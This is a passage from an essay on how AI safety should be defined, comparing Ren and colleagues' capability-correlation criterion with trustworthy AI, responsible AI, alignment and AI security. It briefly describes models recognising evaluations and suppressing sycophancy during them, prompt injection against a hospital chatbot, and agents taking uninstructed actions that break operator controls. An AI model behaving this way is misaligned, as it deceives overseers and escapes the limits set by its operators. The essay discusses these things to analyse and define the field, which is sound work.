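Next, they combined the 12 results into one capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. If there were only two benchmarks and their results rose and fell together, each would get a weight of about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. In the actual study, the combined score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

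Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the last two swap places. The sum of d² is 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

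Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table shows some of the results for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
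| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
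| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with general capability. One of these was MT-Bench, a common measure of alignment, which many people consider the heart of AI safety. Critch had reached a similar view by judgement alone when he gave preference learning one of his lowest scores. The test that includes loan decisions had a low correlation with capability. If the lending audit resembles that test, it has a better claim to be safety research under this criterion than much of the work that laboratories call alignment.

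The word "separable" is slightly misleading here. A correlation of −87.5% is at least as strong as one of 82.2%, so weapons knowledge isn't independent of capability. Ren and colleagues accept the weapons benchmark because more capable models do worse on it, so in effect a problem qualifies if better capabilities don't solve it.

### Does the criterion expel real safety problems?

The hospital's triage model ranks 20 urgent patients a year too low. If a more capable model would halve that number, building it would still look like capability research under Ren and colleagues' definition. Aircraft engineers would find this strange, since an engine that fails less often is both better and safer.

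The conflict goes beyond one example. Unreliability, including making things up, is one of the eight risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. TruthfulQA, which measures one part of unreliability, has a correlation of 81.2%.

Ren and colleagues can answer that they don't consider such work worthless, but expect it to happen anyway and want safety researchers to work on problems that will remain when models improve. They also deny that more capable AI is safer overall, because the same improvements that make a model more truthful can make it more useful to someone building a weapon.

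This is good advice about priorities, but it doesn't show that the hospital's problem is outside the field. The better model may be years away, and patients can die in the meantime.

Judging a benchmark is also different from judging a project, because the correlations compare different models and can't show what a particular technique does. If researchers take one model and make it more truthful without improving anything else, they have made the kind of progress Ren and colleagues want, even if truthfulness usually rises with capability. Ren and colleagues consider this approach of holding the model constant and comparing results before and after. They object that such norms have been weak, because later researchers ignore them and raise their scores with better models. That is a reason to enforce the norm or design better benchmarks, but the original work is still safety research.

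### Can the verdict change?

Whether a topic counts as a safety problem can depend on the choice of measure. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days to which the model gives a 70% chance of rain. Among language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a calibration error to a second quantity that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a very accurate model gets a good score even if its confidence is somewhat off. Ren and colleagues can explain which measure to use in this case, but with a vaguer goal, such as honesty, a researcher might find one test that makes the topic a safety problem and another that doesn't.

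The answer can also change over time. ANLI is a set of language questions that its makers chose because the best models of the day got them wrong. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its scores had an 81.5% correlation with capability. They accept that what counts as safety can shift, and describe safety properties as "a set of desiderata that changes over time". If a new technique made resistance to attacks improve automatically with scale, they would want researchers to move on.

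The paper's figures describe models from mid-2024, so today's models might produce different ones. The paper recommends that developers regularly reassess safety benchmarks as training methods change.

Such changes are desirable in a list of priorities but awkward in the boundary of a field, because a team could begin a project inside AI safety and finish it outside without changing its work. As safety researchers succeeded, less of their past work would count as AI safety.

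Changes in the scores may also be misleading. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. If the most capable models recognised a test for sycophancy and stopped flattering the user until it was over, their scores would rise, and the correlation could go from −66.8% to a high positive figure. By the criterion, greater capability would then appear to be reducing sycophancy, when it had only made the test less reliable.

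Separability can't define the field without some idea of harm, either. A benchmark of whether chatbots use British spelling might have almost no correlation with capability, but it wouldn't measure safety. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. Correlations also can't be calculated for theory and law, which have no benchmark scores, and the study left out topics without well-established benchmarks, such as transparency and hidden "trojan" behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model.

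These problems are much less serious if separability defines the centre of the field and the aim of preventing harm defines its boundary. Suppose one team builds the hospital a larger model that makes fewer mistakes. Another team keeps the existing model and trains it to flag patients for whom its predictions are uncertain, so that a nurse checks them first. Both teams are doing AI safety because both are trying to prevent the same deaths. The second team's work is closer to the centre, because the hospital's supplier would probably have built a larger model anyway.

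## How AI safety relates to trustworthy AI, responsible AI and AI security

The hospital's supplier might advertise either team's work as trustworthy AI, responsible AI or AI security instead of AI safety. These labels apply to different kinds of things, although people often use them as rival names for one thing. "Trustworthy" describes an AI system, while "responsible" mainly describes the people and organisations behind it. AI ethics, like AI safety, is a field of research. Alignment and security can each mean a property of a system or the work of achieving it.

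Suppose the hospital also runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and medicines. Its developer trained it on old messages between patients and staff. A patient asks about the side effects of her tablets, and the answer includes another patient's name and HIV diagnosis. All the labels are relevant to this leak, but they lead people to ask different questions about it.

### Trustworthy AI

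"Trustworthy AI" is mainly a term used in standards and public policy. A European Union expert group did much to spread it by publishing guidelines in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group held that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The IT Law Wiki adds that each of these is necessary but not sufficient, and that the group included robustness because AI systems can cause unintentional harm even when people mean well.

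The group set out seven requirements for a trustworthy system:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The second requirement covers safety, along with security, accuracy and reliability. It includes having a fallback plan, which for the chatbot might mean passing difficult conversations to a receptionist. The leak comes under privacy and the lending audit under fairness. In 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems.

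The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar list in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The list has seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does its job reliably, is safe, and withstands attacks and unexpected events. People can find out about it and hold someone accountable for it, and they can understand its decisions. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly. NIST treats reliability as the base for the rest, since a system that doesn't do its job can't be trustworthy.

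NIST takes its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification. A safe system, used under defined conditions, does not create a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". This is close to the traditional list of harms that Fearnley and Habli start from. The leaked diagnosis doesn't directly endanger any of these, though it might if a violent relative of the patient saw it. The hospital could therefore report that its chatbot was safe but had failed on privacy.

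NIST warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another. Suppose the developer removes all messages from patients with rare diseases, because those patients are the easiest to identify. The chatbot now protects their privacy better but gives worse advice to anyone with a rare disease, which could endanger their health. NIST has no formula for such choices, but it says that risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention, so safety gets some priority over the other characteristics.

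Other standards list different characteristics of trustworthy AI. When NIST compared its list with the one in ISO/IEC 5339, an international standard with guidance on AI applications, it found nothing there that corresponds to "safe" or "privacy-enhanced". The ISO/IEC list came mostly from two earlier standards and describes features of an application, while NIST's describes a system together with its social setting, so the omission doesn't mean that the drafters thought safety was unimportant.

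Governments can also change the lists. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A notice on the framework says the revision is still in progress. The plan doesn't call for removing fairness, but NIST's account of fairness mentions "equality and equity", so the wording could change. In April 2026 NIST announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it was planning a version for critical infrastructure, still under the heading of trustworthy AI.

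### Safety as a part and as the whole

Much of the confusion between AI safety and trustworthy AI arises because the European and American lists treat safety as one property of a system, alongside fairness and privacy, while the all-harms definition treats AI safety as a field that includes most work on both. That definition includes this work because unfair decisions and leaked secrets harm people.

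Suppose a company has 20 people working on trustworthy AI. Three try to prevent physical injuries, two work on security, five on privacy, six on fairness and four on explaining the system's decisions. The company would count three safety staff if it used NIST's list. It would count at least 16 if it used the all-harms definition, assuming that everyone outside the explanation team aims to prevent harm. A journalist comparing two identical companies that used different definitions might conclude that one took safety about five times as seriously as the other.

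The two ways of speaking are compatible because describing a system is different from describing a field. A NIST official can call the chatbot safe but not private, and a researcher who works on preventing such leaks can say she does AI safety research.

Some privacy research may fall outside AI safety even on the all-harms definition. Suppose the patient closes the chat window without reading the diagnosis, and nobody else ever sees it. NIST connects privacy with autonomy, identity and dignity, including people's ability to control what others learn about them. By that standard, the hospital has wronged the other patient even if he never suffers any consequences. But it has harmed him only if losing control of his information is itself a setback to his interests. If it isn't, research that aims only to restore that control is privacy research but not AI safety research.

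If AI safety is defined by catastrophic harm, neither AI safety nor trustworthy AI includes the other. The leak makes the chatbot less trustworthy, but it is not an AI safety problem. Research on whether superintelligence would seek power is AI safety, but it wouldn't help the hospital complete a checklist for its chatbot.

### Responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is mainly about duties and the procedures for fulfilling them. NIST says responsible AI emphasises human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability, and treats managing risk as a key part of it. NIST takes its account of responsibility from international standards, in which social responsibility is an organisation's responsibility for the effects of its decisions on society and the environment. Professional responsibility means that the people who build AI should recognise how much influence they have over others.

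The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, called for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" in its 2019 AI principles. The phrase applies "responsible" to people's conduct and "trustworthy" to the systems they look after. One of the five principles covers robustness, security and safety. Another makes the organisations and individuals who develop or run AI systems accountable for how well those systems work.

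Companies turn such principles into instructions for their staff. The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, requires product teams to assess how a system might affect people. It groups its goals under six principles, including one for reliability and safety and another for privacy and security.

After the leak, someone concerned with responsible AI would ask who decided to train the chatbot on patients' messages, who was supposed to test it, whether anyone has told the man whose diagnosis got out, and how he can complain. The answers might show that the hospital acted responsibly and was unlucky to end up with a faulty chatbot. Another hospital might act irresponsibly, skipping every test, and still happen to get a chatbot that never leaks.

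Responsible AI is therefore a poor synonym for AI safety. Safety is one goal of responsible organisations, and research can show how to achieve it. A study of why language models memorise names would be AI safety research under the all-harms definition, even if nobody at the hospital had a duty to carry it out.

### AI ethics

The term "AI ethics" has a broad meaning and a narrow one. In the broad sense, it is the study of what people ought to do about AI. AI safety depends on ethics in this sense, because somebody has to judge which outcomes are harmful and which risks are acceptable. In the narrow sense, AI ethics is the community that studies fairness, accountability and transparency. Its members seldom write papers with AI safety researchers.

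Safety is one value among many in the broad sense of AI ethics. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety*, an unfinished entry in the glossary of an index on AI and human rights, defines safety as ensuring that systems work reliably and as intended, "without causing harm to individuals, society, or the environment". The entry also covers misuse. This definition is almost as broad as the all-harms definition, but safety is still only one entry in a glossary about rights. Someone can define safety this broadly and still think that ethics covers more.

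An ethicist might ask whether the hospital should have used the messages at all. Patients wrote them to get treatment, and may not have agreed to help a company build a product. This question would remain even if the chatbot had never leaked anything and no patient had been left worse off.

Ethics also covers what to do while a problem remains unsolved. Suppose that each year the chatbot saves 50 lives by persuading people to go to hospital in time, and discloses one patient's diagnosis. AI safety researchers can check both numbers and try to reduce the disclosures. The hospital must also decide whether to keep the chatbot running in the meantime, which is an ethical question that more measurements won't answer.

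### Alignment

Some people use "alignment" and "AI safety" interchangeably. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch, explains how this happened and why he thinks it is dangerous. People worried about extinction introduced "alignment" for the technical problem of building an AI system with goals so close to yours that you could delegate to it and trust it not to act against you. They also used the word more loosely for their own community and for any technical work on preventing AI from destroying humanity.

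Most AI researchers ignored the problem until large language models made it a practical one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given a list of English fruit names with their French translations, ending in "apple", GPT-3 would probably supply "pomme". But it didn't reliably follow instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to turn such models into products that did, and many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

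Krueger objects that this confuses a system's goals with its abilities. The chatbot might reveal the diagnosis because it can't tell a real patient's name from an invented one, which would be a failure of ability. Or its training might have rewarded detailed answers so strongly that it includes names it could recognise as confidential, which would be a failure of alignment. The patient suffers the same harm either way, so AI safety research covers both under the all-harms definition.

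Krueger also distinguishes intent alignment, where a system behaves as someone intends, from value alignment, where it acts according to that person's values. A translation app only has to translate what its user asks, but an agent that acts without waiting for instructions needs to understand much better what its user cares about, especially if the user can't take back control.

A system can be aligned and still do harm. If the chatbot helped the hospital's managers sell patients' records, it would be doing what they intended. Krueger worries about larger versions of this problem, such as AI that helps an illegitimate group seize power, or AI that serves companies that care about profit and not people. A system can also be badly aligned and do little harm. A chatbot that has never had access to medical records can't leak them, whatever its goals.

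Krueger calls the problem of finding out whether alignment has worked "the assurance problem". Suppose the developer tests the chatbot in 10,000 realistic conversations and sees no leaks. If the true chance of a leak in each conversation is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^10,000.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a leak rate just below that. A group of hospitals with a million patient conversations a year could still face nearly 300 leaks. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

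Krueger believes that AI companies cannot prove their models are aligned given the current state of research, though companies might dispute this. Whoever is right, there is a difference between a model being aligned and anyone knowing that it is.

Someone could answer Krueger by defining alignment as making AI serve the real interests of humanity. An AI system that helped its owners seize power would then be misaligned, and "alignment" would be much closer in meaning to "AI safety". But researchers would need another word for the technical problem, and they would still have to find out whether they had solved it.

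### AI security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Lin, Sun and Shroff of Ohio State University, proposes that AI safety deals with unintended harm and AI security deals with deliberate attacks.

They illustrate the difference with Alice and Bob, who exchange messages over a noisy line. For safety, Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from her message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows that noise has changed something. The checksum protects him only against accidents. Eve, who wants to deceive him, can change the message and attach a new checksum that matches. For security against Eve, Alice calculates the number using a secret key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the message, but she can't produce the right number to go with it.

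Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system protects confidential information, prevents tampering and continues to work during an attack. Security problems involve an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. At the hospital, the asset might be the medical records and the adversary a thief. The vulnerability might be the chatbot's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a message, which a thief could exploit through an attack called prompt injection.

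By this test, the original leak is a safety failure because nobody attacked the chatbot. If a thief had used prompt injection to get the diagnosis, it would be a security failure. But Lin and colleagues' list of healthcare concerns puts bias under safety and the privacy of patient data under security. Privacy has to fall under both headings, because theirs covers stolen records but not a chatbot that reveals them without being attacked.

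Misuse is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security, including the use of a chatbot to produce disinformation. But their definition of security mentions only attacks on the system, and someone who uses a chatbot this way may not be attacking it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its advice on dealing with computer incidents. NIST is considering a different division, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The table applies both schemes to four ways a diagnosis might leak.

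| How the diagnosis gets out | Lin and colleagues | NIST's possible parts |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot repeats it to a patient who asked about her tablets | Safety | Malfunction |
| A thief gets it through prompt injection | Security | Cybersecurity |
| A blackmailer asks an ordinary chatbot to identify people in anonymised records | Security | Misuse |
| An AI agent told to tidy the hospital's files sends them to another company | Safety | Unintended action |

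Lin and colleagues classify the blackmailer's case as a security problem because he means harm. NIST would probably group it with malfunctions, because nobody has attacked an AI system.

The intent test helps in choosing a defence, since a checksum won't stop a deliberate attacker. It is less useful for dividing responsibility for a system, because safety and security failures can cause each other. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash. Measures taken for one purpose can also interfere with the other. Publishing details of how a model works helps engineers find its faults, but may help attackers find them too. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate for ordinary users.

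The test also narrows AI safety more than any of the main definitions requires. Under the all-harms definition, AI safety includes both protecting the records from a thief and preventing an accidental leak. Under the catastrophic-harm definition, it includes work to stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons, if the attack would be large enough. Lin and colleagues would call much of that work security. They accept that a broad use of "AI safety" can suit public debate, but think researchers and policymakers now need more precise terms.

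### Ng's case for "responsible AI"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng would drop the term "AI safety" altogether. He wrote *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025) during an international summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance had said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Ng agreed that people should talk about something else. He wanted to stop harmful uses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes and unsafe medical diagnoses, but thought the word "safety" put the blame in the wrong place.

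Ng compares AI to a laptop, which people can use well or badly. He thinks it would be a mistake to call the laptop itself safe or unsafe. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so he thinks only its applications can be safe or unsafe. The term "responsible AI" reminds people of their duty to avoid building harmful applications and to discourage others from misusing good ones.

Ng concedes that some machines are unsafe however well people use them. A badly built aeroplane may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. His argument therefore depends on whether an AI model is more like a laptop or an aeroplane.

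In some respects an AI model is like an aeroplane. Suppose the chatbot's developer sells the same model to 200 hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. All of them use it carefully and for good purposes, but the model memorised the diagnosis during training and might reveal it to any of their customers. Because the hazard comes with the model, the developer could remove it once, while each buyer would have to discover it and find a way round it. Even laptops are an imperfect example for Ng, since manufacturers have recalled some whose batteries caught fire.

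National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports on guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 for developers who train and test AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or controls. Actions that an attacker instructed, for instance through prompt injection, don't count as uninstructed. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system itself.

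The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. An operator who gives an agent too much access shares responsibility for what it does, and Ng could call this a matter of application. But if the agent's instructions were harmless, a full explanation also has to include how the agent itself works. The guidance doesn't cover how common such incidents are, so it supports the claim that models can be hazardous but doesn't show how hazardous they are.

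Ng is right that a system's safety depends on how people use it, which is a good reason to ask what a system is safe for. Habli makes the same point in his definition by referring to harm caused by "the use of AI", and he still keeps the word "safety". This dependence on use doesn't justify renaming the field, because the term "AI safety" doesn't imply that AI is dangerous in itself, any more than "road safety" implies that roads are.

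Ng also claims that the Bletchley Park summit slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, because it wasted time on science fiction. He gives no evidence for this in his letter. Replacing the term would also leave the hospital without a word it needs, because its managers have to know both whether they acted responsibly and whether the chatbot will leak again.

For nearly the opposite reason, some people would replace "AI safety" with the old word "friendliness". They think a machine much more powerful than people might never be safe in the ordinary sense, so what would matter is whether it was well disposed towards them. "Friendliness" may suit the goal of the people who first worried about superintelligence, but it doesn't fit more ordinary kinds of safety, such as a chatbot keeping medical records confidential.

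### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

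Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. This was partly true, because the institute had already been testing models for dangerous abilities. But it had previously listed systemic discrimination as relevant to safety, so the announcement narrowed the institute's stated scope.

The institute also uses "security" differently from Lin and colleagues, who mean protecting AI systems from attackers. The British government mainly means protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm, but the institute's work extends beyond that. Later in 2025, the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which Lin and colleagues would classify as safety.

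The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the government's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre would help American companies innovate while making sure their products met national security standards. It would also examine foreign AI systems for their effects on US interests.

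The tasks that followed reflect the change in priorities. NIST (2026) listed work it had taken on under the AI Action Plan, including national security evaluations and tests of whether Chinese models were aligned with the Communist Party's "talking points". "Alignment" here means agreement with a party's opinions, which has little to do with the technical problem that Krueger describes. In April 2026 the centre evaluated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST also reports an agreement under which the centre helps evaluate AI systems that federal agencies want to buy.

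The institutes' international network also changed its name. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' shared technical work and avoids a choice between "safety" and "security".

The American centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's explanation that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". NIST's *Center for Advancing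 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the main point of contact between industry and the government for testing and research on commercial systems.

The order renamed the technology but kept its legal definition. That definition broadly covers machine-based learning systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com article about how NASA is carrying out the order. The bank's lending model would qualify, so a federal official would have to call it super intelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the same word to mean an intellect far beyond any human's.

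Work on the safety of advanced AI has continued under the new names. CAISI helped write the October 2026 guidance on agents that take uninstructed actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping such agents under control has been a central concern of AI safety since its early days. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* still describes the centre as testing advanced models for safety and capabilities, and reports a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's advisers. NIST continues to promise help with "trustworthy and responsible" systems. The lending audit has lost more official support than research on loss of control, since the British institute has said that it will not focus on bias and NIST is removing references to diversity and equity from its framework.

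## Can people with different moral views endorse the same definition?

Someone who endorses a definition of AI safety may be endorsing its aim, its boundary or an order of priorities. Imagine a grant committee made up of a human rights lawyer, a Catholic priest and a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they increase total welfare. All three want to prevent harm from AI, so they share an aim. They may also accept the same boundary, agreeing that the lending audit and a study of AI-designed viruses both serve that aim. If they can fund only one of the two projects, they may still disagree about which to fund.

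A definition of AI safety has to state the field's aim and what it covers. It doesn't have to rank the problems within the field, just as a definition of medicine doesn't have to specify whether cancer or malaria deserves more money. If endorsing a definition required agreeing on a ranking, people with different moral views could hardly be expected to endorse the same one.

People often treat disagreements about priorities as disagreements about what counts as AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes a "distraction argument", which holds that a focus on unlikely but enormous disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Someone who makes this argument can accept that both kinds of work are AI safety and object only to how funders divide the money. The safety and ethics research communities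 also overlap more than this dispute suggests. For example, both try to make opaque models understandable, though one calls this transparency and the other interpretability.

### Agreement for different reasons

The political philosopher Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens permanently disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He thought a state could make everyone share one doctrine about such questions only through oppression. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposing doctrines support the same principles of justice for moral reasons of their own. He compared the principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises.

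His model case has three groups of citizens. The first supports basic liberties because its religion teaches toleration, and the second because it follows a moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third relies on no wider doctrine and thinks that the political values involved normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement like a treaty between hostile states, which each side keeps only while it serves its interests. In the sixteenth century, he says, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. Toleration between them would have ended as soon as one side became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting the shared principles even if their own group took power.

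Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which matter much more than the name of a research field, but his test is easy to apply here. If people worried about extinction gained control of every AI safety fund and still counted the lending audit as AI safety, they would be part of an overlapping consensus on the all-harms definition, but if they dropped it at once, they had only accepted a modus vivendi. Critch's account of the mid-2010s, in which people worried about extinction used the broad term as a euphemism, sounds more like a modus vivendi. Bias researchers who adopt the term only because governments fund it would also fail the test.

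A utilitarian might accept the all-harms definition because Harding and Kirk-Giannini have persuaded her that it would help reduce harm. Her support doesn't depend on who is in power, but she would withdraw it if she decided that a narrower concept prevented more harm. Rawls similarly worried that utilitarians might support restricting some people's liberties if that maximised total welfare. The priest, who thinks every victim has a claim to protection, has a steadier reason to keep the audit inside the field.

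Rawls adds that agreement on principles is worthless without agreed ways of assessing evidence and applying the principles. Researchers who study AI risk don't agree on all of these. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask whether failures in present-day systems demonstrate future trouble on a small scale or whether extrapolating from them is a mistake. Two people could therefore agree that AI safety means preventing catastrophes and still disagree about whether an experiment on today's chatbots counts as AI safety.

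*Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* describes the consensus as agreement on a family of liberal conceptions of justice. People might likewise agree on a family of AI safety definitions that give the same answer in most cases, without settling on one. That would be enough to run a joint conference, but it wouldn't help a funder decide about the lending audit, because the definitions give different answers there.

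### Agreement on particular cases

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes a more modest kind of agreement. People in a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. Two judges may agree that the police must not arrest a man for handing out leaflets, though one thinks he has a natural right to speak and the other thinks free speech produces better governments.

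People can also agree on an abstraction and leave the details open. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) says that agreeing on phrases such as "freedom of speech" lets people write constitutions, and agreeing on particular practices lets them live under those constitutions. In one of Sunstein's examples, reproduced in the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

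Both kinds of agreement occur in AI safety. The foundation's committee might agree that the field prevents harm from AI but disagree about half the grant applications. Or it might unanimously fund a test of whether a chatbot can help someone make nerve gas, although its members could never agree on a general rule.

Stix and Maas apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some people concentrate on present problems and others on long-term ones. They recommend incompletely theorized agreements when people share an urgent practical problem but can't settle their disagreement soon, and they note that such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. For AI, their examples include rules on military uses and measures against disinformation. They also discuss limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. Someone focused on the present may support a law limiting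 these systems because companies already use them to influence behaviour, while someone focused on the distant future may support the same law for fear that one generation could use them to impose its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas also argue that a divided community has less influence. They describe how a public quarrel between two nanotechnologists in 2003 left people with a caricature of the whole field. By contrast, biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set common standards. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases make the claim plausible, but three chosen examples can't show that unity caused the successes. For instance, the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons for wanting a treaty.

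Stix and Maas acknowledge several dangers. An agreement may collapse when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led them to a better one. They may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which is too vague to guide anyone. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements tied to specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

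"Preventing harm from AI" is nearly as vague as "responsible AI development", so a definition of AI safety carries the same risk. The committee could reduce that risk by attaching a list of agreed examples, to be used as courts use precedents. It might list bias audits and weapons tests as inside the field, and adding languages to a translation model as outside it. Members would then compare each new application with the list. They could do this without sharing a moral theory, although they would still disagree about cases unlike anything on the list.

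People with different moral views might also decide to manage without a common definition. Stix and Maas don't want the two communities to merge, and they expect some projects to matter to only one of them. Groups can agree on a policy without first agreeing that they belong to the same field.

### A word that groups share but read differently

Wang thinks "AI safety" already works as a boundary object, a loosely shared idea that lets different communities cooperate without a precise definition. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which safety seems to cover civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreigners who train models. A civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity specialist could each find their own concern in the order.

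In another of Wang's examples, sharing the word "safety" hides a conflict. US restrictions on exporting advanced chips mostly concern competition with China. They also count as a safety measure if safety means limiting who can build the most capable systems. But rising tension between the two countries might increase existential risk as much as the restrictions reduce it. People who support the restrictions in the name of safety may never discuss that trade-off.

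Wang also asks "safety for whom?" People worried about extinction answer that they mean everyone. He replies that talk of humanity in general can hide people already harmed by automated systems that work as designed, such as women rejected by hiring algorithms. He wants people to keep arguing about what safety means because he sees that argument as part of democratic politics.

This is a good explanation of why such different groups have kept using the same term. It gives less support to any particular definition, because people who endorse the same term may disagree about what it covers. The lawyer and the biosecurity specialist could both praise a new "AI safety fund", then discover when it announces its first grants that they wanted it to support different work.

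### What the word "harm" leaves open

Moral views differ about what harm is, so the all-harms definition may not be morally neutral, even though almost everyone opposes harm. The most common theory is the counterfactual comparative account, which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes as comparing how well off a person is with how well off she would have been if someone had not acted. The comparison needs a baseline, and the paper proposes choosing a default action or policy instead of always comparing with doing nothing.

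Suppose 100,000 people apply for a disability benefit to which they are entitled. Caseworkers would have wrongly refused 5,000 of them. A new AI model wrongly refuses 3,000, including 1,000 whom the caseworkers would also have refused. If the baseline is the caseworkers' decisions, the model makes 2,000 people worse off and 4,000 better off. If the baseline is a correct decision, it makes all 3,000 worse off. If the baseline is each applicant's situation before the decision, those who had never received the benefit have lost nothing.

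In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends comparisons over time, like the last one, against the usual objections. She also discusses non-comparative accounts, on which being badly off is itself a harm. On such an account, someone who can't afford food after the refusal would be harmed, whatever her situation was before.

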